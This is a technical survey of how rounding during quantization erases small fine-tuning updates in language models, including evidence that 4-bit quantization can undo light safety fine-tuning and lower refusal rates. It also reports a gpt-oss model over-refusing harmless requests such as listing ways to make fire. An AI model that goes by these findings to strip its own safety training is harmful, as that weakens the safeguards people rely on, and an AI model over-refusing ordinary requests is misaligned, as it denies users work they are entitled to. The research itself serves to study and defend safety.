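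Supervised fine-tuning can also lose small updates if the software keeps no fp32 copy of the weights. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) reports that, in models that control robots, rounding erased between 96 and 99.95 percent of individual weight updates at a learning rate of 0.00001. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B directly in bf16 needed a higher learning rate than training in fp32. With stochastic rounding, the best rate fell to the fp32 level. The low percentages that Zhu and colleagues found for supervised fine-tuning therefore may not hold for a model whose training software is unknown.

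Frozen weights don't always make a model worse before quantization. In *Predicting Lost Updates Is Not Enough to Choose a Rounding Policy*, Shang (2026) continued training Pythia-410M, a small language model, and accurately predicted what share of its weights would stay unchanged at each of the first 64 updates. But after 256 updates, nearest rounding gave a lower validation loss than either stochastic rounding or 32-bit weights.

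## What if the base model was already quantized?

Rounding is most likely to erase a small update when the base model was quantized before fine-tuning. Small updates usually survive on average because weights are scattered across their cells, so some are close enough to a boundary for the update to move them across it. In a quantized base, every weight is exactly on an allowed value. If the second rounding uses the same allowed values as the first, any update smaller than half a step disappears.

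Several common workflows quantize a model twice. QLoRA trains an adapter on a base stored in 4-bit NF4. A developer who wants a single 4-bit file may convert that base back to bf16, add the adapter and round the sum to 4 bits. OpenAI released most of gpt-oss's weights in MXFP4, and DeepSeek released its V3 model in FP8. Anyone who fine-tunes these models in bf16 and then converts them back to their original format requantizes them.

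An OpenAI guide on adapting gpt-oss to Korean recommends training in bf16 or with QLoRA, merging the adapter, and then quantizing to MXFP4. It adds that developers can skip merging and quantizing if their serving software can load the adapter separately. Because gpt-oss uses MXFP4 only in its feed-forward layers, the second rounding would affect the guide's optional adapters for those layers but not its basic adapter, which changes only attention weights.

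QLoRA users can often get the original bf16 weights of their base model. Merging the adapter into those weights instead avoids the problem, although the adapter was trained to work with the rounded ones.

### A sharp threshold

Suppose the largest weight in the running example is −0.064, which INT4 can store exactly. After the first quantization, every weight in the group is a multiple of 0.008. A weight at 0.016 has to move by more than 0.004 to reach another cell. Fine-tuning moves it by 0.0001, one-fortieth of that distance, so the second quantization rounds it back to 0.016.

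| Size of update | Scattered weights that change cells | On-grid weights that change cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.25% | none |
| 0.0020 | 25% | none |
| 0.0039 | 49% | none |
| 0.0041 | 51% | all |

No on-grid weight crosses a rounding boundary, so the projection ratio is 0 however many weights there are. If fine-tuning moves a million on-grid weights by 0.0001 each, rounding removes all of those changes.

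Finer rounding may not help either. At 8 bits the step is 0.0005, and every multiple of 0.008 is also a multiple of 0.0005. So the weights still start in the middle of their cells, and the update is still smaller than the half step of 0.00025 needed to move them out.

NF4's allowed values are unevenly spaced, so how large an update must be to survive rounding depends on where the weight starts and which way it moves. If the largest weight is 0.064, a weight at zero has to rise by about 0.0025 or fall by about 0.0029 to round to a different value. A weight at the second-highest allowed value, about 0.046, has to rise by 0.0089 or fall by 0.0051. An update of 0.0001 is too small at every allowed value. Among larger updates, those that move a weight towards zero survive more easily, because the spacing widens farther from zero.

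Even a model released in bf16 has on-grid weights if the tuned model will also be stored in bf16. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) trained a LoRA adapter to correct small mistakes in how Nemotron-3.5, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights, carries out coding tasks. The median update was only 1.5 percent of the gap between neighbouring bf16 values, and 2.6 percent of the updates reached half a gap.

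They merged this adapter into NVIDIA's bf16 release and, for comparison, into its compressed release, keeping NVIDIA's scales. The compressed release stores some layers in FP8 and others in NVFP4. NVFP4 is a 4-bit format that uses the same FP4 numbers as MXFP4 but in blocks of 16, each with an FP8 scale. The table compares the length of the change that remained after rounding with the length of the trained update. Mamba layers are an alternative to attention, and shared experts are feed-forward layers that process every token.

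| Part of the model | Kept in bf16 release | Kept in compressed release |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 34% | 12% (FP8) |
| Mamba input layers | 32% | 8% (FP8) |
| Shared experts | 37% | 0% (NVFP4) |
| All trained parts | 34% | 7% |

None of the 4-bit values changed. The 34 percent figure for bf16 overstates how much of the update survived, because each weight that crossed a rounding boundary moved by the full gap between adjacent bf16 values. The remaining change had a cosine similarity of only 0.26 with the trained update, which gives a projection ratio of about 0.09.

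Sandha and colleagues conclude that rounding doesn't act like unbiased noise. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yuan and Yuan, who found projection ratios close to 1 after 4-bit rounding. Their bf16 models had not been rounded to 4 bits before, so the weights were scattered across much wider cells.

### When the scale changes

The threshold is this sharp only if the second quantizer uses the same scale as the first. The scales may differ because fine-tuning can change the largest weight in the group.

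In INT4, a small change in the scale makes little difference. If the step in the example grows from 0.008 to 0.0080125, a weight at 0.016 is 1.997 steps from zero, still rounds to 2, and becomes 0.016025. The whole group is scaled up by 0.16 percent, regardless of how fine-tuning changed each weight. The largest weight would have to grow by roughly 7 percent before any other weight rounded to a different whole number. In NVFP4, neighbouring FP8 scales are 6 to 12 percent apart, so a small change usually rounds back to the same scale and the weights stay the same.

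MXFP4 is less predictable. Its power-of-two scale either stays the same or changes by at least a factor of two. Suppose a block has a scale of 1/64 and its largest weight is 4/64, or 0.0625, and fine-tuning lowers that weight by 0.0001. The standard conversion sets the scale from the largest weight rounded down to a power of two. That power is now 1/32 instead of 1/16, so the scale falls to 1/128. The largest weight the block can hold is then 6/128, or about 0.047, so the update of −0.0001 becomes about −0.0156.

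Other software sets the scale by dividing the largest weight by 6 and rounding the result up to a power of two. If the largest weight is 6/64, the most that a scale of 1/64 allows, any increase in it doubles the scale to 1/32. A weight of 0.5/64, or 0.0078, is then exactly halfway between two allowed values, zero and 0.0156, so even a tiny update to that weight determines which way it rounds. The same is true of weights stored as 1.5 times the old scale. Doubling the scale therefore moves some weights from the middle of a cell to its edge, where rounding preserves an update's direction but greatly increases its size.

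### Merging an adapter into a 4-bit model

In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an adapter's benefit survives requantization. They fine-tuned four models already in 4-bit formats, using LoRA adapters and a learning rate of 0.00005. They then converted the base weights to higher precision, added the adapter and rounded the result back to the original format.

One of their tasks was Banking77, in which a model sorts bank customers' messages into 77 categories. It has about 9,600 training examples. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Merged" means after rounding to the nearest value.

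| Model | Format | Base | Tuned, not merged | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | NVFP4 | 49.2 | 93.0 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | NVFP4 | 69.6 | 92.8 | 69.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | MXFP4 | 73.9 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MXFP4 | 60.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 |

Merging erased nearly all the improvement in the two NVFP4 models but little of it in the two MXFP4 models. Larger updates in the MXFP4 models don't explain the difference, since the median update in gpt-oss-120B was 45 to 200 times smaller than the distance to the nearest rounding boundary.

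The MXFP4 models kept their improvement because the software rounded scales up. In gpt-oss-120B, the adapter raised the scale of 30.2 percent of the blocks. Requantizing the base without the adapter changed nothing, so the updates were responsible. Li and colleagues then merged the adapter into only some of the blocks and tested the model on AG News, which involves sorting news stories by topic:

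| Blocks that received the adapter | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base) | 74.6 |
| Only those whose scale stayed the same | 74.7 |
| Only those whose scale rose | 89.6 |
| All | 89.4 |

All of the surviving improvement came from the blocks whose scale had risen. The surviving change did not look much like the trained update (their cosine similarity was 0.14 in a typical matrix), but its component in the update's direction was larger than the update itself. We would expect this if many weights had landed on a boundary and then jumped in the direction of their updates, though the researchers didn't test that explanation directly.

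#### Why a more accurate quantizer can erase more

Li and colleagues also tried a quantizer that searches for the scale with the smallest rounding error. A better approximation of the tuned weights should preserve more of the fine-tuning, but this one erased almost all of it, even in the MXFP4 models. These are the shares of the Banking77 improvement that each method kept:

| Model | Nearest value | Smallest error | GPTQ |
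|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 13% | 94% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1% | 0% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 96% | 3% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 94% | −10% | 98% |

The format can store the old weights exactly, so the quantizer can choose them again, with an error no larger than the update. When the update is tiny, almost any other choice is farther from the tuned weights, so the quantizer that comes closest to the tuned model returns the base model. The old weights were the best available choice in 99.4 percent of 140,000 blocks sampled from Llama and in all 120,000 blocks sampled from gpt-oss-120B.

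An update smaller than half a step can still change the quantized weights if the quantizer can also change the scale. Li and colleagues give an example in which fine-tuning changes a block's weights from 4 and 1 to 3.525 and 0.7625. Neither update reaches its rounding boundary, but halving the scale makes 3 and 0.75 available, and that pair is slightly closer to the tuned weights than 4 and 1. This exception needs updates that cover 95 percent of the distance to the boundary, far larger than those in the experiments.

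GPTQ preserved most of the improvement in all four models. After rounding each column of weights, it adjusts the remaining columns to offset the error. When the base model is already on the grid, that error is the update that rounding just erased, so lost updates can accumulate in later columns until some weights cross a rounding boundary. When Li and colleagues ran GPTQ with the same error-minimizing scales that had erased the AG News adapter, accuracy rose from 75.6 to 92.1.

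With nearest rounding, Llama kept 15 to 24 percent of its improvement on the three classification tasks, even though the change that remained in a sample of its matrices was only about 1 percent as long as the trained update. Li and colleagues don't explain why. They also didn't test NF4, the usual QLoRA format. Based on the arithmetic, small updates should disappear in NF4 too, because its scale follows the largest weight closely, as INT4's does.

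### Requantizing gpt-oss after teaching it to refuse less

NVIDIA's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025) describes a test involving safety-related behaviour. NVIDIA engineers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b in bf16 to reason in languages other than English and to stop refusing harmless requests. For the second purpose, they used *FalseReject* (2025), a dataset of prompts that look dangerous but aren't. The original model, for example, refused to list five ways to make fire.

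| Version of gpt-oss-20b | Multilingual, pass rate | FalseReject, pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, MXFP4 | 16% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned, bf16 | 99% | 98% |
| Fine-tuned, then rounded to MXFP4 | 89% | 59% |
| With quantization-aware training, MXFP4 | 100% | 97% |

Rounding removed 57 percent of the improvement on FalseReject but only 12 percent on the multilingual task. On FalseReject, the model moved back towards its original refusal behavior, as it would if rounding had erased part of the update. NVIDIA did not report comparing the weights, so general damage from rounding may also have contributed.

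We can't estimate how large the updates were because NVIDIA doesn't give the learning rate or the number of training examples for the first round of fine-tuning. FalseReject includes 15,000 training pairs for reasoning models such as gpt-oss, but the engineers may have used fewer. The multilingual data probably came from the 1,000-example dataset in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning a Multilingual Reasoner with Hugging Face*. If so, the behaviour learned from the smaller dataset survived better, and the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the multilingual behaviour depended more on the attention weights, which stayed in bf16.

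The loss on FalseReject is also much larger than any loss Li and colleagues saw with gpt-oss-120B on their classification tasks, where nearest rounding kept at least 86 percent of the improvement. The two experiments used different model sizes and tasks, and may have used different scale rules. Neither result is enough to reliably predict what requantization will do to another fine-tuned version of gpt-oss.

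#### Training with the rounding included

Quantization-aware training avoided nearly all of the loss. It keeps a high-precision copy of the weights but rounds them each time the model processes a training example, so the training loss reflects the rounded model's behavior. Rounding has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves the rounded value the same. The software therefore ignores the rounding when it calculates the gradient and applies the result to the high-precision copy. Small updates can add up there until a weight crosses a rounding boundary, and the next training loss then reflects the new rounded value.

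NVIDIA's engineers applied quantization-aware training as a second stage after ordinary fine-tuning, with a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.0001. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* reports that skipping the first stage lowered accuracy. It also reports a final pass rate of 98 percent on both tasks, slightly different from the 100 and 97 percent in the table. The second stage also gave the model more training, and neither post includes a model that received the same extra training without the rounding. Still, it seems unlikely that extra training alone would have raised the FalseReject result from 59 to 97 percent.

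Even with this kind of training, very small updates may never reach the threshold. Sandha and colleagues used a similar method on Nemotron, rounding the merged weights at every training step. With the same learning rate for all formats, no 4-bit value had changed after 105 steps. They calculated that those weights would need a learning rate about a hundred times higher, which would defeat the purpose of a small, targeted update, so they left the 4-bit weights frozen and trained other layers instead.

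For the bf16 release, where some weights could move, they compared the method with ordinary LoRA. Both merged models kept 34 percent of their update's length and had changed by the same total amount. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests tasks in a computer terminal, the model trained with rounding scored 69.1, the ordinary LoRA model 63.5, and the base model 63.3, all on the same test setup. The same amount of surviving change therefore improved the score much more when training accounted for the rounding. However, only the better model's training also imitated the serving software's 8-bit attention arithmetic, so the rounding may not explain the whole gain.

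### Choosing a scale that preserves the update

Yu and colleagues propose delta-aware quantization, which leaves the fine-tuned weights as they are and changes only how the quantizer sets its scales. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on a small set of dialogues written in a distinctive style, then rounded it to FP8. They scored the model's style and general ability from 0 to 2.

Yu and colleagues compared the ordinary scale, set by the largest weight, with scales chosen by three kinds of search. The first minimized the rounding error, the second maximized the share of weights whose change from the base kept the right sign, and the third maximized the cosine similarity between the original update and the quantized one. They ran each search over three ranges of scales. The table shows the lowest style score for the first search and the highest for the other two, all with blocks of 128.

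| Version of DeepSeek-V3 | Style | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Base, bf16 | 0.215 | 1.501 |
| Fine-tuned, bf16 | 1.709 | 1.438 |
| FP8, ordinary scale | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| FP8, smallest rounding error | 0.260 | 1.571 |
| FP8, best sign match | 1.718 | 1.380 |
| FP8, best cosine similarity | 1.647 | 1.463 |

Choosing the scales that minimized rounding error removed almost all of the new style but left general ability intact. A developer who checked only rounding error and general ability would have chosen the version that had lost its fine-tuning. The scales that best preserved the signs restored the style completely, even though they left the rounded weights more than twice as far from the fine-tuned ones.

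Yu and colleagues attribute the loss to a general tendency of error-minimizing quantizers to favour the base model. DeepSeek's release format suggests a more specific cause. The official weights were in FP8, and the researchers converted them to bf16 before fine-tuning, so the base weights already lay on or very near an FP8 grid. A search for the smallest error could recover nearly the original scales, and most of the weights would then round back to their old values. Li and colleagues found this pattern in the MXFP4 models. The narrowest search range, which sampled scales close to the ordinary one most densely, produced both the smallest rounding error and the lowest style score, which also fits this explanation.

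This explanation is an inference and is probably incomplete. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with one scale for each channel, a whole line of weights in the matrix. A single scale can't match the separate scales of all the released blocks along that line, so most of the weights should have been off the new grid. Minimizing the error still lowered the style score to 0.440, compared with 1.323 for the ordinary scale. The same test on a model first released in bf16 would show how much of the loss depends on the base weights already being on the grid.

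## Does quantization undo light safety fine-tuning?

Quantization can undo light safety fine-tuning, at least when the training software has frozen most of the weights. In the closest thing to a direct test, Yuan and Yuan spent 150 training steps teaching a small model to refuse unsafe requests. Rounding that model to FP4 cut its refusal rate from 99 to 48 percent. When they repeated the training with stochastic rounding, which lets most of the weights move, the model still refused nearly every unsafe request at 4 bits.

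Surveys of released models have found even larger drops in refusals with some 4-bit quantizers and almost none with others. These surveys didn't include quantized versions of the models from before safety training, so they can't show whether rounding erased that training. Some of their results suggest other causes.

### Three explanations for a drop in refusals

Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of unsafe requests before quantization and 60 percent afterwards. Rounding may have erased the safety update and returned the model to its earlier behaviour. Or the update may have survived, but rounding errors in the rest of the model disrupted a fragile behaviour. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) warns that even generic disturbances, such as noise in the weights or hardware faults, may weaken a model's safety. The drop may also be a measurement error, either because the test used too few prompts or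 because quantization changed the wording of some refusals and the rule for spotting them missed those.

To tell these apart, researchers can quantize the base model (the model just before safety training) in the same way as the tuned model, then compare the weights and behaviour of the two quantized models.

| Explanation | Projection ratio of the safety update | Behaviour of the quantized tuned model |
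|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Near 0 | Matches the quantized base |
| Rounding noise | Near 1 | Need not match the base, and may be incoherent |
| Measurement | Any value | The drop shrinks with more prompts or a better rule |

The base has to be quantized too because rounding can change how often it refuses. In Yuan and Yuan's test, the base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, refused 6 percent of unsafe requests in full precision, 20 percent in FP4 and 22 percent in NF4. A tuned version that refused 20 percent in FP4 would be back at its base's rate for that format, but comparing it with the full-precision base would suggest that some of the training had survived.

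Checking whether quantization undoes safety fine-tuning requires comparing both the models' weights and their behavior. Two models with different weights can refuse equally often, and an update can remain in the weights while its effect on behavior weakens, as happened under NF4 in the hidden-preference study.

It is easier to check whether a difference in refusal rates is due to chance. With 300 prompts and a refusal rate near 50 percent, the difference between two independently measured rates has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Giving both models the same prompts and counting the answers that changed usually reduces this error. This method doesn't account for differences between training runs, which can only be measured by training with several seeds.

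### A small refusal fine-tune

Yuan and Yuan took 400 unsafe requests from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer them with a template refusal. They mixed in 400 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. The learning rate was 0.00001, and they ran each version with three seeds.

They tested the models on 100 new unsafe requests and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The rule matched a manual check for 534 of 540 replies, which included answers to harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of unsafe requests that each model refused.

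| Model | Weights changed | Full | FP4 | MXFP4 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 6 | 20 | 10 | 22 |
| Tuned, nearest rounding | 8% | 99.0 | 48.3 | 85.7 | 96.7 |
| Tuned, stochastic rounding | 67% | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Tuned, fp32 master weights | 58% | 99.0 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.3 |

In FP4, the behaviour of the model trained with nearest rounding moved 64 percent of the way back to that of the quantized base. The projection ratio for its weights was 0.24, compared with 0.998 for stochastic rounding and 0.991 for fp32 master weights. Both results suggest that the fine-tuning was partly erased.

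Counting refusals understates how much of the training FP4 removed. FP4 lowered the probability of the refusal template from 90.8 to 11.9 percent, close to the quantized base model's 6.0 percent. The model always chose the most likely next token in this test, so a refusal could lose much of its probability and still appear if no other reply became more likely. NF4 also lowered the template's probability, to 68.0 percent, but the model still refused 96.7 percent of the unsafe requests.

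The clearest case of erasure came from pruning rather than quantization. After Yuan and Yuan set the smallest 20 percent of the weights to zero, the model trained with nearest rounding refused 12.3 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 13 percent for the pruned base model. The template's probability was 6.14 percent in one model and 6.13 percent in the other, and the projection ratio was 0.000.

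Small updates alone don't explain the loss. At this learning rate, 150 steps in the fp32 run would move a weight by less than 0.002, even if every step pointed the same way. In the running example, that is less than half the distance from the middle of a 4-bit cell to its edge. The fp32 update still survived quantization because it wasn't confined to weights near zero.

These models learned something cruder than proper safety training would teach. Yuan and Yuan also gave them 100 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are safe. In full precision, the tuned models refused between 93 and 98 percent of them. Quantizing to FP4 lowered this to 28 percent in the model trained with nearest rounding. The experiment shows that rounding can erase a template learned in 150 steps, but it covers only one small model, and a more careful safety fine-tune might depend on different weights.

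### Large losses in AWQ and GPTQ models

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026) is the broadest survey. It covers 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Eleven of the combinations are 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ checkpoints. Most of the others use GGUF, a family of formats popular for running models on personal computers.

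Kadadekar looked for models that kept their quality but lost their refusals. Kadadekar measured quality with metrics such as BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer. A model counted as a hidden danger if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints met this definition. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

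| Model | Refusals, AWQ | BERTScore, AWQ | Refusals, GPTQ | BERTScore, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −61.8 | +8.3 | −68.2 | +8.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −22.7 | −0.8 | −20.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | −15.9 | −1.5 | −12.3 | −0.3 |
| Phi-2 | – | – | −55.5 | +3.2 |

The larger losses are too big to be due to chance. All the published changes are multiples of 1/220, which suggests that each model was tested on 220 prompts. The standard error of a difference would then be at most 4.8 points. The 12-point loss is less certain, because it is one of the smallest to pass the cutoff among 45 comparisons.

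How refusals are counted matters more. Kadadekar counted them both by searching for refusal phrases and by using a language model as a judge, and for one model the two rates differed by 65 points. The largest change under GPTQ was 68 points with the phrase search but 51 with the judge. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 90 percent of 11,470 answers, and its results did not remove any model from the danger list. The losses are therefore probably real, but their exact size depends on the counting method.

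#### Signs that erasure isn't the cause

The survey includes no quantized base models, so it can't show whether quantization erased the fine-tuning. Three of its results suggest that something other than erasure affected at least some of the models.

Phi-2 lost 55 points, but Microsoft released it as a base model, without instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, so there was no separate safety update for rounding to erase. Quantization instead disrupted refusal behavior that phi-2 had learned in its main training.

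The GGUF models also kept their refusals at roughly 4 bits. In the Q4_K_M format, the judge's scores changed by at most 2.7 points in each of the six models. If the safety updates had simply been too small for 4 bits, we would expect losses there too. But formats differ in how they treat weights near zero, so this doesn't rule out erasure under AWQ or GPTQ.

The gain of more than 8 points in BERTScore for Llama-3.2-1B is also suspicious, because rounding rarely improves answers that much. A difference in prompt format or serving software between the original and the quantized models could raise one score and lower the other, although Kadadekar reports using the same decoding settings for all of them.

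Kadadekar also measured a direction associated with refusing in each model, by taking the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In every AWQ and GPTQ model, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the one in the 16-bit model, even where refusals had collapsed. The signal was apparently still there, as in the hidden-preference study, but no longer led to the same behaviour. This would be stronger evidence against erasure if Kadadekar had also measured the direction in the base models, which might already have had a similar one.

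Neurons that responded very differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. This was true overall, not only in the models that lost their refusals, so it doesn't explain why only some models failed. Models that lost refusals also tended to open their remaining ones in more varied ways, which was a better warning sign than rounding error.

### Smaller changes, and some in the other direction

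*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, November 2026) tested two Qwen3 models at 8 bits and with two kinds of 4-bit quantization. It used SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model goes along with requests to deceive. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model fulfilled, so higher numbers are worse. The last row gives the percentage of the smaller model's SORRY-Bench answers that were too repetitive to be coherent.

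| Model and measure | 16-bit | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, unsafe requests | 14.7 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, deceptive requests | 42.7 | 47.0 | 45.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unsafe requests | 56.7 | 59.8 | 60.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, incoherent answers | 3.1 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 42.0 |

On unsafe requests, AWQ made the 4-billion-weight model slightly safer and INT4 made it slightly less safe. Each change is about 4 points, and with 300 prompts the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points, so both could be due to chance. The 11-point rise on deceptive requests is less likely to be due to chance.

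The 21-point rise in the smaller, 1.7-billion-weight model looks like general damage. INT4 made 42 percent of its answers incoherent and cut its score on a programming test from 41 to 9 percent. One answer to a request for an insult was a loop about "insinuating". A judge may well count rambling without a refusal as compliance. Agnihotri and colleagues didn't quantize the base models either, so their results can't show whether quantization erased the safety fine-tuning, but erasure is hardly needed to explain this model's rise.

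Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five quantizers. They report that quantization consistently weakened safety, and more so in Korean and Arabic than in English. Models usually get less safety training in languages other than English, so their refusals in those languages could be more fragile, or the part of the update that produces them could be smaller and easier to erase. The researchers compared each quantized model only with its own full-precision version, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

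The conclusion that fairness also consistently got worse is too strong. All five quantizers improved Qwen2.5-7B's overall score on StereoSet, a test of stereotyping, by 0.6 to 1.9 points.

Other studies have also found that moderate quantization can leave safety intact or improve it. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites 2024 work by Hong and colleagues in which 4-bit models were sometimes at least as trustworthy as the originals. One study reviewed by Al Hakim and colleagues found that moderate quantization may make models harder to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests). Another found that GPTQ and AWQ helped against attacks developed on other models but left the quantized models more open to direct attacks.

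Such improvements don't fit the simplest version of erasure, in which quantization moves a model back towards a base that refuses less. But rounding noise can raise refusals while erasure lowers them, so an unchanged or higher refusal rate doesn't prove that the update survived. The effect of rounding noise can be large. FP4 quantization alone raised refusals by 14 points in the Qwen2.5-1.5B base.

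### Light fine-tuning and full post-training

The released chat models in these surveys were trained far more than the BeaverTails model. A lab's post-training typically includes instruction tuning on large datasets, training on human preferences and often reinforcement learning, with safety examples mixed in. The total update can be much larger than one from 150 steps at a low learning rate, and it can change many more of the weights.

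Zhu and colleagues' comparison of released models supports this, at least for supervised fine-tuning. It left at most 19 percent of the weights unchanged, compared with 92 percent in the BeaverTails run with nearest rounding. An update that changes most of the weights should survive 4-bit rounding on average, unless the base model's weights were already on the grid. If a fully post-trained model loses many of its refusals, rounding noise is therefore a more likely cause than erasure of the whole safety update.

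A late safety correction is more vulnerable to quantization. A developer might find that a finished model answers some dangerous question and briefly fine-tune it on a few hundred refusals. With a low learning rate and bf16 storage, the correction might mostly change weights near zero, and FP4 could remove it while leaving the earlier safety training in place. The model's score on a general refusal benchmark might barely change, because the lost correction affects only a narrow set of requests. This is an inference from the BeaverTails result, as none of these surveys tested such a correction.

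### Quantizers that try to protect safety

Most quantizers try to keep the model's outputs close to the original's overall, without giving safety any special weight. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a second goal, which is to stay away from the pretrained model. In simplified form, their quantizer minimizes

KL(tuned ‖ quantized) − 0.75 · KL(pretrained ‖ quantized)

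where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term covers the 500 tokens that the tuned model considers likeliest. The second covers the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the tuned and pretrained models. The quantizer leaves the trained weights fixed and learns how to scale and rotate them before rounding, using 128 samples of ordinary text.

They tested it with both weights and activations in 4 bits, which does more damage than rounding only the weights. The table gives accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. OSTQuant is the method they built on.

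| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, 16-bit | 50.3 | 42.7 | 61.9 |
| Tuned, 16-bit | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
| Round-to-nearest, 4-bit | 37.5 | 35.9 | 36.5 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 36.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| OSTQuant, 4-bit | 57.5 | 48.9 | 66.5 |
| With contrastive loss, 4-bit | 60.1 | 49.7 | 66.8 |

Round-to-nearest left every model scoring well below its pretrained version, so it did much more than undo the tuning. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 7 to 118 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 8 to over 5,000 in Qwen2-7B, which means these models had stopped working. Wee and colleagues didn't quantize the pretrained versions, which would probably have collapsed too, so the scores can't show whether quantization also erased the tuning.

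The contrastive loss scored 2.6 points higher than OSTQuant on Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.8 and 0.3 points higher on the other two models. The largest gain may be partly luck. On the same model and benchmark, the score was 58.7 with a weight of 0.2 on the second term, 58.1 at 0.5, 60.1 at 0.75 and 59.0 at 1. This uneven pattern suggests noise of about a point, and Wee and colleagues picked the best setting. The method is only slightly slower than OSTQuant, taking 26 minutes instead of 22 to quantize Llama-2-7B on one GPU. It also requires the pretrained model, which developers of open models often publish but other developers usually don't.

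Al Hakim and colleagues protect individual weights instead. They measure how sensitive the model's loss is to each weight, once on a set of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions. A weight gets a high safety score if the loss is much more sensitive to it on the harmful requests. They calculate a fairness score in a similar way, add the two scores, keep the highest-scoring weights in 16 bits, and quantize the rest to INT4. They report that this substantially reduces the decline in safety and fairness without retraining.

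Keeping a weight in 16 bits preserves its update exactly, but it also removes that weight's rounding noise, so a better safety score could come from either effect. The method also selects weights by how much the model's loss depends on them, not by how far safety training moved them, so it could leave out many near-zero weights that each carry a tiny part of a light update.

*Q-resafe* (2025) repairs a quantized model by training it again on safety preferences. Wee and colleagues object that this needs curated safety data and works only when the weights alone are quantized. *Q-resafe* also tests quantization methods that include some fine-tuning, using three kinds of training data: ordinary helpful examples, ten examples that teach the model to obey its user, and harmful requests with harmful answers.

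According to Al Hakim and colleagues, this study and another found that methods combining quantization with training damage safety more than rounding alone. But fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals even in full precision. If refusals fall after training and quantization, some of the loss may come from the new training data rather than rounding.

### Does quantization also undo harmful fine-tuning?

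If rounding can erase a safety update, it should also be able to erase a harmful one, because the arithmetic depends on where the weights are and how far they move, not on what the training was for. Quantization might then make a model safer if later fine-tuning had weakened its safety.

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a quantization step to restore lost safety, but the method involves much more than rounding. It first fits a simple linear classifier at each layer of the original, safe model to separate activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones. When quantizing the fine-tuned model, it adjusts the scaling factors and clipping limits to keep activations on harmless prompts as they were and move activations on harmful prompts back to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary. The method needs only 50 harmless and 150 harmful prompts.

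Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on Alpaca with different shares of harmful examples mixed in, then its weights and activations were quantized to 8 bits. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts to which the model gave a harmful answer.

| Harmful share of training data | Fine-tuned | After Q-realign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 40.4 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 44.2 | 8.7 |
| 20% | 51.0 | 11.0 |

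With a 10 percent share, accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 48.3 to 47.8 percent. The method also worked on two other models, lowering the rate from 67.1 to 4.0 percent on Gemma-2-9B and from 60.4 to 5.8 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the Llama model gave harmful answers 13.6 percent of the time. With 4 bits for both, the rate dropped to 2.9 percent, but MMLU accuracy fell to 28.4 percent, close to guessing, so Tan and colleagues rightly don't count the drop as an improvement in safety.

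The safety objective probably caused most of the reduction in harmful answers. When the share of harmful prompts in the calibration data fell from 75 to 50 percent, the rate of harmful answers rose from 8.7 to 15.8 percent. If rounding alone had erased the harmful update, the mix of prompts should have mattered much less. The default precision was also 8 bits, at which rounding is less likely to erase an update than at 4 bits.

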